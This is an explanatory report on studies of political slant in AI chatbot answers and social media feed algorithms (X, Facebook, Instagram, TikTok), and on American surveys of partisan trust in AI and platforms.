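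With the instruction, the answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Asked about the death penalty, one of Google's models gave strong arguments for and against, acknowledged uncertainty and noted that the states remain divided. Readers saw less slant in the neutral answers, thought them better and were more inclined to trust them. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the instruction reduced the perceived left lean most among Republicans.

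Republicans also became more interested in using the models, though the researchers describe the increase as modest. A large increase would have been surprising, because people have many reasons for using or avoiding a chatbot, and a few anonymous answers about politics won't change most of them. People who say they would use a product also may not go on to use it.

The experiment does not show how much tone and content each contributed to readers' preference, because the instruction changed both at once. An answer could call the death penalty a complex issue that deserves careful consideration, then give three arguments against it and none in favour. Some readers might well rate that answer as neutral because it sounds cautious. Separating the two effects would require varying the hedging while keeping the arguments fixed.

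Even so, the result suggests that much of the perceived lean is a default that an operator can change with a sentence or two of instructions.

### Do people actually prefer neutral answers?

In the late-summer run, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave much higher quality ratings to answers that readers had judged unslanted than to answers judged slanted toward either party. Republicans still rated Republican-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions rather than a chatbot that echoes their views.

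People may call an answer unslanted because they like it, so the preference for "unslanted" answers may partly be a preference for answers they agree with. Ratings alone can't rule this out, because perceived slant and perceived quality both come from readers' reactions to the text.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by building the slant into the answers. Their 200 questions, taken from Reddit posts, covered 20 issues and ranged from neutral to emotionally charged. Five models gave their default answers. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more answers to each question, one from each side of the issue and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

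The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans, who first gave their own position on an issue and then read one answer without knowing which model had written it or how. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response", and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The table groups participants by whether they were on the more conservative or more liberal side of each issue, regardless of party.

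| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

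These numbers support a weaker version of Hall's conclusion. People don't strictly prefer neutrality, since they gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side. Compared with those answers, approval was only about 0.06 lower for balanced answers, but more than 0.25 lower for answers that took the other side. If everyone has to get the same answer, the balanced one does best, with an average approval of 0.685 across the two sides against about 0.61 for either one-sided answer.

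The drop in approval for balanced answers varied a lot by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower. One participant objected that there weren't two sides to school vouchers. Yet when participants rated fairness, balanced answers scored at most 2% below answers on their own side on average. Many people apparently see balanced answers as fair but like them a little less than answers they agree with.

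Stray and colleagues use approval to define neutrality itself. They first discard any answer if another one would win more approval from one side without losing any from the other. From what remains, they choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

minimise |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

The first step matters because an answer can easily have a small gap when neither party likes it much. On the table's averages, Grok's default answer has a gap of only 0.01, but both Democrats and Republicans rate the balanced answer higher, so the first step eliminates Grok's. When applied to each issue separately, the rule selected the balanced answer on 12 of the 20.

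Grok's small gap also averages over large differences between issues. Its answers appealed more to liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and more to conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. These results are not directly comparable with those from 2025, when Grok was the most left-slanted model, because both the model and the measure had changed. The other four models' default answers still appealed more to liberals, by 0.06 to 0.12. On a few issues, such as school vouchers, most models' default answers appealed more to conservatives.

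### From perceived slant to bias

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall are fairly careful in interpreting their ratings. When OpenAI responded to their study by saying that ChatGPT's guidelines require it to be objective about politics, they answered that they were measuring how the models look to users by default, not what the companies intend. Their data support that claim well. Hall is a paid adviser to Meta, whose Llama models were in the study, but the readers didn't know which model they were rating and anyone can download the data.

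Readers, like the Post's scoring rule, may count accuracy as slant, so their ratings alone don't show that the models are biased. The researchers doubt that this explains their results. They argue that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and that Democrats, independents and Republicans all saw the slant.

The agreement across parties is weaker support for this than it seems, because readers from both parties can agree on whom an answer helps without agreeing that it is unfair. For example, a Democrat in 2025 could reasonably say that an answer stating that tariffs have raised consumer prices favours the Democrats, and also consider it correct. It helps somewhat that the paired question was about bias and not just about which party benefits, but a reader may not separate the two.

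*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* criticized the Post's test because some of these questions don't divide the parties. The objection is weaker here because readers decided which side each answer favored, whereas the Post's scoring assigned each position to a side in advance. A Republican who also opposes authoritarianism had no particular reason to mark an answer opposing it as Democratic.

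Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, piloted all 30 questions with 100 Americans and kept only half. They dropped questions on which nearly everyone agreed, on which people of all political identities mostly chose a neutral position, or which respondents considered very unimportant. But each person answered only three questions, so each question had about ten respondents, too few to say with confidence that any particular one is uncontroversial. They kept the questions about tariffs and Russia. People can disagree strongly about partly factual questions, so filtering for disagreement doesn't remove the problem of accuracy.

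The death penalty, abortion and gun control are better cases for the researchers because facts alone can't settle them. If a model asked about the death penalty gives only the reasons for abolition, calling its answer slanted seems right. Perceived slant is decent evidence of actual one-sidedness on these questions, but poor evidence on tariffs.

Answers with a low slant score can also leave out some people's views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,208 Americans to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented their own perspective. They sorted the participants into groups with similar opinions, and counted a model as representing a group if the group's average rating was at least 4. On gun control they found six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them, and the other seven models represented none.

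Across the seven models and 15 questions that both studies covered, models that readers considered less slanted tended to represent fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Still, the researchers plausibly suggest that a model can look neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that reflects hardly anyone's own view.

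All three studies recruited only Americans, and their results may not apply in other countries. Readers in Britain or Canada, where the state pays for most health care, would probably not see support for a public system as a sign of left-wing bias. In countries with several large parties, a single scale from one party to the other would make little sense. The approval method should adapt more easily, because it requires only people's positions on an issue and can handle more than two groups.

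### Can a model stand in for the readers?

Hall told Harrison that regularly running surveys of this size would cost too much. LLMs could grade the answers instead, but their grades often differ from readers' perceptions. Grimmer noted that the models couldn't assess slant the way the respondents did, even though they could write more neutral answers when told to.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) later found moderate agreement between human and LLM ratings of political slant. Three people rated 100 answers on a scale from −3 (extreme left) to +3 (extreme right), and their average scores had a correlation of 0.626 with the average scores of three LLM judges. The two sets of scores therefore share about 39% of their variation (0.626 squared). The researchers chose answers on which the LLM judges agreed with one another least, so agreement may be higher on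 other answers. However, the three people were volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, not a cross-section of voters. The correlation would also be the same if the judges had placed every answer one point too far to the right, so it doesn't rule out a consistent lean in their scores.

LLM judges seem to do better when they have human data. Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written opinion and some of that person's ratings, and had it predict the rest. Its ranking of the eight models was close to the human ranking (a rank correlation of 0.88), although it consistently overrated Claude. Ranking eight models is easier than judging a single answer, because many individual errors cancel out. Hall similarly suggests that companies survey a small group of users from time to time and train the grader on their responses. They would still need readers from both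 parties, but far fewer.

### Neutral answers and accurate answers

Even if a company could predict readers' reactions perfectly, it couldn't use them alone to decide what its chatbot should say, because readers may find a false statement neutral or a true one slanted. Hall calls neutrality "not a panacea" and argues that some matters of fact or principle should outweigh perceptions of slant. Hall thinks a model should lay out the main perspectives and be open about uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or a question depends on competing values, but should say so when the evidence is overwhelming.

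It is hard to tell which situation applies. A question about carbon taxes involves both the physics of warming, where the evidence is overwhelming, and who should bear the cost, which evidence can't settle. A chatbot that applied the neutral instruction to the whole question might hedge on the physics, while one that treated the whole question as factual might present a particular tax as the only reasonable policy. Neutrality can also favour existing policy, since an answer that concludes "both sides have a point" gives nobody a reason to change it.

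Stray and colleagues are more optimistic about combining approval with accuracy. They expect readers to object to misleading arguments from the other side, so an answer that both sides approve of would have to be reasonably accurate. Requiring approval from both sides could help catch false claims that one side has an interest in challenging. It would do little about misconceptions that both sides share, and it might penalise accurate statements that one side firmly rejects. Stray and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis. They can't test it with their own data because they chose questions about values and left out purely factual disputes. Hall and colleagues planned to have readers rate answers on issues where the facts are clear. Hall said people might hear bias in the tone of a chatbot that says it is just giving them the facts.

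## Field experiments and audits of news feeds

Studies of chatbots mostly measure what an answer contains or how readers judge it, while research on news feeds has also tested whether a feed changes people's political opinions. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign real users to different versions of a feed and survey them some weeks later. Audits with automated accounts are cheaper, but they measure only what the feed shows. Nearly all of this work comes from the United States, and much of it concerns X, formerly Twitter.

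### The 2023 experiment on X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran an experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's involvement. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and asked which of its two feeds they normally used, the algorithmic "For you" tab or the chronological "Following" tab. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and paid them a small amount to stick with it. A total of 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after.

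At the start, 76% of participants used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the study contains two experiments. In the first, some of the 1,206 chronological users switched to the algorithmic feed while the rest kept the chronological one. In the second, some of the 3,759 algorithmic users switched to the chronological feed while the rest kept the algorithmic one. The table shows each group's results at the end.

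| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

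The top row gives the average share of people's priorities that were issues Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Switching the algorithm on raised that share by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It also raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) and the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0).

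These intervals are wide, and the first two come close to zero, so the size of each effect is quite uncertain. An index that combines all the questions on policy and current events is better evidence, because it leaves less room for picking out the few that happened to move. Switching on shifted the index 0.12 SD in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), which would move someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th. That is small for any one person, but it came from changing a single setting for seven weeks.

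Gauthier and colleagues detected no effect on partisanship or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Their combined estimate for the two outcomes was −0.004 SD. Opinions about a prosecution in that summer's news are probably easier to change than a party identity held for decades.

The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved. The researchers warn that the sample is too small to test such differences reliably, because only about a quarter of participants started on the chronological feed.

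Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts rose from about 15% of the chronological feeds to 17% of the algorithmic ones, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, while posts from news organisations fell from 27% to 11%. Switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right, even though liberal posts there still outnumbered conservative ones by almost two to one. A count of the posts alone might have suggested that X leaned left in 2023, but the experiment measured the effect of a change in what people saw, and that change favoured conservatives.

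### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

Among people who already used the algorithm, turning it off had no detectable effect on any political outcome. A small sample can't explain this, because this group was three times as large as the other. The combined index moved by 0.017 SD, and a reversal of 0.12 SD would have been easy to detect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to whom people follow. When a user switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, it shows posts from unfamiliar accounts, including those of conservative activists. The user follows a few of these accounts and continues to see their posts if the user later switches back to the chronological feed.

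Someone who has long used the algorithmic feed went through this months or years ago, so switching the algorithm off leaves those accounts in place.

To check this, the researchers looked at the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Participants who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed chronological, by 0.18 SD (0.05 to 0.32), but they didn't follow a larger number of liberal accounts. What the algorithm showed them can't alone explain this difference, because it raised the share of posts from liberal activists by 3.1 points and from conservative activists by 2.8. Users must have responded differently to liberal and conservative activists, perhaps because many liberals on X already followed the activists they liked.

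The researchers also compared the two groups' chronological tabs after the experiment. In the group that had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 points higher (2.6 to 15.5), an increase of about 60%. The tabs hadn't differed before the experiment. This is good evidence that using the algorithm for a few weeks changes what people see after they leave it.

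The experiment is weaker evidence that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions. The researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so opinions could have shifted because of posts that the algorithm showed directly. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been the most direct test of whether the shift in opinions persists.

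The two starting groups also differ. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers can't rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control. And because the algorithmic feed is the default, many chronological users had probably seen it before the experiment.

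The table offers some further support for the explanation. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on had similar results to those who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% and 41.0%, respectively, took a negative view of Zelensky. This would be expected if the newcomers were catching up, but it could also be a coincidence, since the two groups were made up of different kinds of people.

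### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before these results, the main evidence on feed algorithms came from Meta. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with the company to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users engaged less with the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers found no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms, including one on reshared posts, also found no change in opinions.

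The Meta and X experiments agree where they tested the same thing. In both, switching the algorithm off changed the content of people's feeds a good deal but didn't change their opinions. Neither experiment found an effect on affective polarization. The Meta experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, so it doesn't show that feed algorithms have no effect on politics.

The disagreement is over what would have happened if Meta's users had started without an algorithm, which neither experiment can show. Facebook's algorithm may have already shaped whom people followed, as X's seems to have done, or it may never have changed anyone's opinions, so there was no effect to persist.

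Facebook's feed gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, note that Facebook's algorithm showed people more posts from politically like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. An algorithm that gives liberals more liberal posts and conservatives more conservative ones could leave average opinion unchanged. It might still push the two sides apart, but the experiment found no sign of that when it turned the algorithm off.

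Meta's algorithm may also have been unusual during the experiment. It showed fewer untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed, and Duskin and colleagues cite later work suggesting that this resulted from a temporary measure. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that users wouldn't normally get.

Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes the followed accounts along with the algorithm. Deactivation reduced political polarization in 2018 and reported votes for Trump in 2020, although the 2020 result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation, but people who leave Facebook also lose their friends' posts and gain free time, so the changes may have little to do with the accounts an algorithm once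 suggested.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the X and Meta results complementary and attributes the difference to the platforms' dynamics and business models. That seems right but incomplete. The X experiment removes the best reason to think feed algorithms have no political effect, but it doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm had one.

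### Moving hostile posts up or down

Another experiment on X, published by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, did change affective polarization, or how people felt about the other party. They used a browser extension, which can rearrange a page before the user sees it and so needs no help from the platform. As Gauthier and colleagues describe it, the extension identified posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then moved them up or down within the algorithmic feed. People who saw less of this material felt warmer towards the other side than they otherwise would have, and people who saw more of it felt colder.

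This result may be compatible with the 2023 experiment, which found no effect on affective polarization, because switching between X's two feeds changes many things at once. The algorithmic feed has more activists, which might make people angrier, but it also has more entertainment and fewer news stories, and some of these changes may cancel out. The extension moved only one kind of post.

The 2023 result therefore shows that this particular switch had no measurable effect on partisan hostility, but it doesn't rule out effects from other changes to a feed. A platform could probably reduce hostility by ranking such posts lower, without changing the balance between Democratic and Republican content. An evenly balanced feed could still make Democrats and Republicans dislike each other more.

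### Audits with automated accounts

A field experiment needs thousands of volunteers and several weeks. Many researchers instead create accounts, run them with software and record what the platform shows. This method can't measure whether a feed changes people's opinions, but it lets the researcher control whom the accounts follow and what they watch.

Duskin and colleagues audited Twitter during the 2022 midterms, in the first weeks after Elon Musk bought the company. They created 20 accounts, each initially following one Democratic or Republican candidate in a close Senate race. Twice a day, software made each account follow six more users, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from people retweeted by users the account already followed. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, leaving 18. By November, five followed mostly left-leaning users, five mostly right-leaning users and eight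 a mixture.

From 2 to 25 November, the software collected the top 50 posts from both feeds twice a day, about 90,000 posts in total. The researchers scored each post's author from −1 (retweets mainly left-leaning influencers) to +1 (retweets mainly right-leaning ones). The algorithmic feed was 0.12 further right than the chronological one. The gap between accounts that followed right-leaning networks and those that followed left-leaning ones was 1.54, about 13 times as large.

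The 2023 experiment suggests that the algorithm and the network aren't separate influences, so the algorithm may matter more than that comparison implies. If the algorithm affects whom people follow, some of the network's apparent effect is a delayed effect of the algorithm. This audit couldn't have detected that, because its automated accounts followed people according to a fixed rule, not in response to posts in their feeds.

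The chronological feeds of left-leaning accounts were further left than the people they followed, probably because some of those people posted more than others, so the algorithm's rightward shift brought these feeds back towards the network's average. The algorithm moved the feeds of mixed and right-leaning accounts away from the middle. For right-leaning accounts, it also doubled the share of sessions with a false or unsupported election rumour, from 14% to 28%.

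The accounts in that audit never liked or replied to anything, unlike most real users. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to make the behaviour more realistic by having an LLM run each account. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and Pew's political typology, such as a progressive or a conservative of a given age and state. For every post, the LLM decided in character whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. They ran 1,120 of these accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024.

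Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed amplified toxic, polarizing and right-leaning content but did not significantly amplify left-leaning content. Right-leaning personas saw less left-leaning content than they would have in the chronological feed. The audit's timing limits these findings, because it began on the day Trump won the presidency, when conservatives had more to celebrate and may have posted more popular material than usual.

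#### TikTok in the 2024 race

TikTok is harder to compare with a neutral baseline because its main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared Democratic accounts with Republican ones in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*. Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, they set up 21 new accounts on phones that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Of 567 runs, 323 lasted long enough and had a suitable match from the other party.

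Three LLMs classified the videos by majority vote. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that favoured their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side. The pattern held in all three states, and videos attacking the Democrats accounted for most of it. About 27% of the recommendations of Trump's own videos went to Democratic accounts, while about 15% of those of Kamala Harris's went to Republican accounts.

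The researchers checked whether popularity could explain the gap. They built 48 simple models in which TikTok recommended videos in proportion to likes, comments, shares, followers and similar measures. None produced a gap as large as the real one, and most predicted a tilt towards the Democrats. The four measures on which Republican videos did better together explained at most 5.7% of the gap.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but not every explanation based on engagement. TikTok can see how long each person watches before swiping away, but outsiders can't. The researchers concede that such a hidden measure could matter, though they think it is unlikely to be strong enough.

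Another possible explanation, which the popularity checks don't cover, is that the algorithm recognises topics better than opinions. "#trump" was among the hashtags that Democratic channels used most, because so many of their videos criticised Trump. If someone watched 400 such videos, the algorithm might recommend videos by Trump's supporters because they share the same topic. The effect would be symmetrical only if Republican channels discussed Harris just as much. The classification is also incomplete, because the models used English transcripts, which were available for less than a quarter of the videos.

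### What exposure can't show about intent

Ibrahim and colleagues define bias as a difference in recommendation rates. By that definition, TikTok was biased in 2024, even if nobody at the company intended it. An audit of exposure can't establish that someone chose to help the Republicans, though many readers will take "bias" to mean that, because a deliberate boost and an accident of ranking can put the same posts on the screen.

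X illustrates how such an accident could happen. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) describes a study in which researchers recorded the feeds of 715 American users in the autumn of 2024 and surveyed their values. Participants tended to follow accounts that matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. Replies seemed to be the cause. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they disliked, and the algorithm appeared to give replies more weight than likes. The resulting feedback loop was stronger for Democrats.

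*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) reports that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like under weights that accompanied X's 2023 code. Suppose a Democrat has a 10% chance of liking a Democratic senator's post and no chance of replying to it. The same person has no chance of liking a conservative activist's post, but a 1% chance of replying angrily. If only likes and replies count, and a like has a weight of 1, the senator's post scores 0.10 and the activist's scores 0.27, so the activist's post ranks higher.

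Users' own replies can't fully explain the shift, because the automated accounts on X never replied to anyone and the algorithm still moved their feeds to the right. Other people's replies may have contributed, if the algorithm treats a post that provokes many users as promising for everyone. The study of the 715 users was also observational, so it can't show for certain that the replies caused the change in their feeds. Ziv Epstein, one of its authors, told Gault that Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike, or that X may have more right-wing content to begin with.

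Before Musk owned Twitter, a team inside the company led by Ferenc Huszár had already found that the algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and media. Musk's preferences therefore can't have created the tilt, though they could have added to it later. The 2023 experiment took place under Musk's ownership but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and it can't separate the earlier tilt from any effect Musk had.

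Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as a rule in the code, an internal message or an employee's account. Bekavac and Mayer write that audits of outputs can show how a system behaves but not why. Even the published code is incomplete, so it gives only part of the explanation. The two researchers traced X's 2025 version backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the system relies on a model, list or setting that X hadn't released. The missing parts include much of what decides how posts rank.

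### X's ranking since 2023

X has changed the algorithm since participants used it in 2023, and has brought Grok into it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

According to Bekavac and Mayer, the 2025 version used Grok as a language model inside the existing system to label posts, help detect spam and unsafe material, and supply information for the ranking. The public code shows where the system calls Grok, but not the instructions Grok receives or how it reaches its decisions. If Grok labelled one side's angry posts as unsafe more often than the other's, the feed would have the same slant, and outsiders couldn't detect it from the code.

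X then changed the ranking itself. Musk said the algorithm has been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. X released code for the new system in January 2026 (on 20 January, according to PPC Land). Its central model uses the transformer design of Grok-1, an older language model from xAI. Previously, engineers wrote many rules and chose which facts about a post the system should consider. The new model instead learns what to show from each user's past engagement.

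xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes the ranking model as Grok-1's code adapted for recommendations. The chatbot itself doesn't read every post and promote the ones it agrees with, so the tests that found political leanings in Grok's answers reveal little about the ranking model. Any slant in the ranking would more likely come from the behaviour the model learned to predict, or from choices about which behaviour to reward. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, considers the new code less transparent than it first appears, because a learned model now controls the selection of posts.

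X kept changing the system through 2026. The May update added new components for interpreting content and finding candidate posts. In July the company fixed a fault that may have shown users more accounts they didn't follow in the main feed, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). The fault could have strengthened the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues describe, since people can only discover new accounts that the feed shows them. On 20 October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced two more changes intended to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies.

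Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on the Grok-based ranking, so it is unclear whether all its results still hold. The finding about following accounts probably does, because the mechanism behind it doesn't depend on which model does the ranking. X still mixes in posts from accounts that users don't follow, and a user who follows one of them will keep seeing its posts until they unfollow it.

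The direction of the effect is less certain. Studies found a tilt to the right before Musk's purchase and in 2022, 2023 and 2024, across several versions of the algorithm, which suggests that the cause doesn't depend on any one version. If the cause is the extra weight on angry replies, the October change could weaken it. If it is the larger number or greater popularity of conservative posts, a model that learns from engagement could well reproduce the tilt. The size of the effect, 0.12 SD, is the least likely to carry over, because it depended on that summer's news, who was using X at the time and how much the two feeds differed.

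Quattrociocchi expects that an algorithm built for engagement could amplify a different political side in other countries, depending on the content that local media and users supply. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor who also commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks a similar rightward effect is possible outside the United States but has not been tested.

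## Surveys of partisan trust in AI and social media

By 2026, Republicans in the United States trusted AI somewhat more than Democrats did. The difference was small when pollsters asked about the information chatbots give, and larger when they asked about AI companies or the government's ability to regulate AI. Republicans trusted social media less than Democrats did and were more likely to believe that platforms censor political views, although Democrats had grown more suspicious too.

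### Trust in what chatbots say

*State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling centre, found that chatbots were the least trusted of 15 sources of information about the government. Respondents, surveyed from 29 July to 10 August, rated their trust in each source regardless of how often they used it. 7% trusted chatbots a great deal or quite a bit, 22% trusted them a moderate amount, and 71% trusted them only a little or not at all, down from 81% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share who get such information from a chatbot at least once a day rose from 6% to 11%.

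The same 1,036 people were less distrustful when AP-NORC asked whether information from AI, chatbots or search results is reliable and factual: 49% were not very or not at all confident, and 9% were extremely or very confident. This question wasn't limited to information about the government, and it included search results, which people have relied on for much longer. Swenson and Sanders (2024) reported in *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results* that about two-thirds lacked confidence in 2024.

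Few pollsters ask directly whether chatbots are politically biased. The Center Square, a news service, came closest with its *Poll* of 2,585 voters from 1 to 4 June 2026. It asked how much they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information on politics and current events, and 57% answered "not very much" or "not at all". The question covers both accuracy and bias, so a voter who thinks chatbots are fair but make things up would give the same answer as one who thinks they are accurate but partisan.

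Distrust was 49%, 57% or 71% in surveys from a single summer, depending on the question. The differences between the parties are much smaller than this 22-point range. The table adds results from Verasight and *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

| Survey, 2026 | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Center Square, June, 2,585 voters | Trusts AI for accurate and unbiased political information | 39% | 34% | 28% |
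| Verasight, March, 1,000 adults | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% | 67% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, voters | Very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates this year | 54% | 60% | 68% |

The Center Square describes its party figures as the share of voters who trust "a great deal", but they almost certainly include voters who gave a milder answer, since at most 43% of all voters expressed any trust.

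No single row is strong evidence of a partisan gap. The Center Square surveyed 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats, so its 5-point difference has a margin of error of more than 4 points, and weighting usually makes such margins larger. Verasight's sample is even smaller. But Republicans were 4 to 6 points more favourable in all three surveys, so a small real difference seems likely. Independents were the most sceptical in all three. Age matters more than party, at least for voting advice. Verasight found that 48% of people aged 30 to 49 were comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate, compared with 22% of those aged 65 and over.

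This result is somewhat odd given how people rate actual answers. In the ratings of anonymous chatbot answers that Harrison described, Americans in both parties saw a left lean, and Republicans saw a larger one. If perceived slant determined trust, Republicans would trust AI less than Democrats do.

The most likely explanation is that most people answer survey questions about "AI" without thinking about what chatbots say about politics. Gottfried and colleagues at Pew asked adults to name the first type of AI they think of. Chatbots were the most common answer, but only 29% mentioned them, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Someone who thinks of a work tool, a fake video or a science-fiction robot isn't judging how ChatGPT answers questions about abortion. It may also be that Republicans notice the slant and find chatbots useful anyway. General surveys can't distinguish these explanations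 because they rarely show respondents a chatbot's answer.

### Trust in companies and the government

In its February 2026 survey, Pew asked 5,119 adults how much confidence they had in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew counted independents who lean towards a party as members of that party.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
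|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | No meaningful party gap | 53% | No meaningful party gap | 65% |

The parties swapped places on the question about regulating AI after the White House changed hands. AP-NORC found the same reversal in trust in the government more generally. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. Answers to the AI question therefore probably reflect feelings about the current administration more than views on AI policy. If so, the gap should reverse again when a Democrat becomes president.

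An administration's popularity can't explain the partisan gap in confidence in AI companies as directly, since voters don't choose who runs them. The share of all adults with little or no confidence in the companies was 59% in both years, but Republicans became more confident and Democrats less so. The Harris Poll, a research firm that measures corporate reputations, attributes the change partly to the administration's embrace of AI and partly to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated wealth. Its surveys give some support to the second explanation, with 40% of Democrats expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, against 32% of Republicans (Axios, 2026). Neither explanation has much to do with whether chatbots are politically slanted.

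Here too, the wording of the question affects the level of trust. The Next Web cites a Pew survey from March 2025 in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. In the February 2026 survey, at most 39% of Republicans can have had that much confidence in the government to do so. Trust may have fallen in those eleven months, but people may also trust their country more than their government. Similarly, Good Morning America reports that 69% of Americans in a June 2026 CNN poll trusted AI developers only a little or not at all to do what is best for users, which is 10 points above Pew's figure for a lack of confidence in companies.

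Neither party has gained much from these attitudes. The polling project Navigator Research found that 23% of Americans trusted Democrats to handle AI and 25% trusted Republicans.

### Whether the parties use different chatbots

American news audiences have partly sorted themselves by party, and chatbot users could do the same. Conservatives might move to Grok, for instance, and liberals to Claude. Complaints about slant might then fade because fewer people would use a chatbot they consider hostile, but the parties would also have less information in common.

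So far there is little sign that Republicans and Democrats are choosing different chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. Among all adults, 49% use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, so only about 5% use chatbots but not ChatGPT. Republican chatbot users make up about 22% of adults. Even if everyone in that 5% were a Republican, roughly three-quarters of Republican chatbot users would still use ChatGPT. The same calculation gives a slightly higher share for Democrats.

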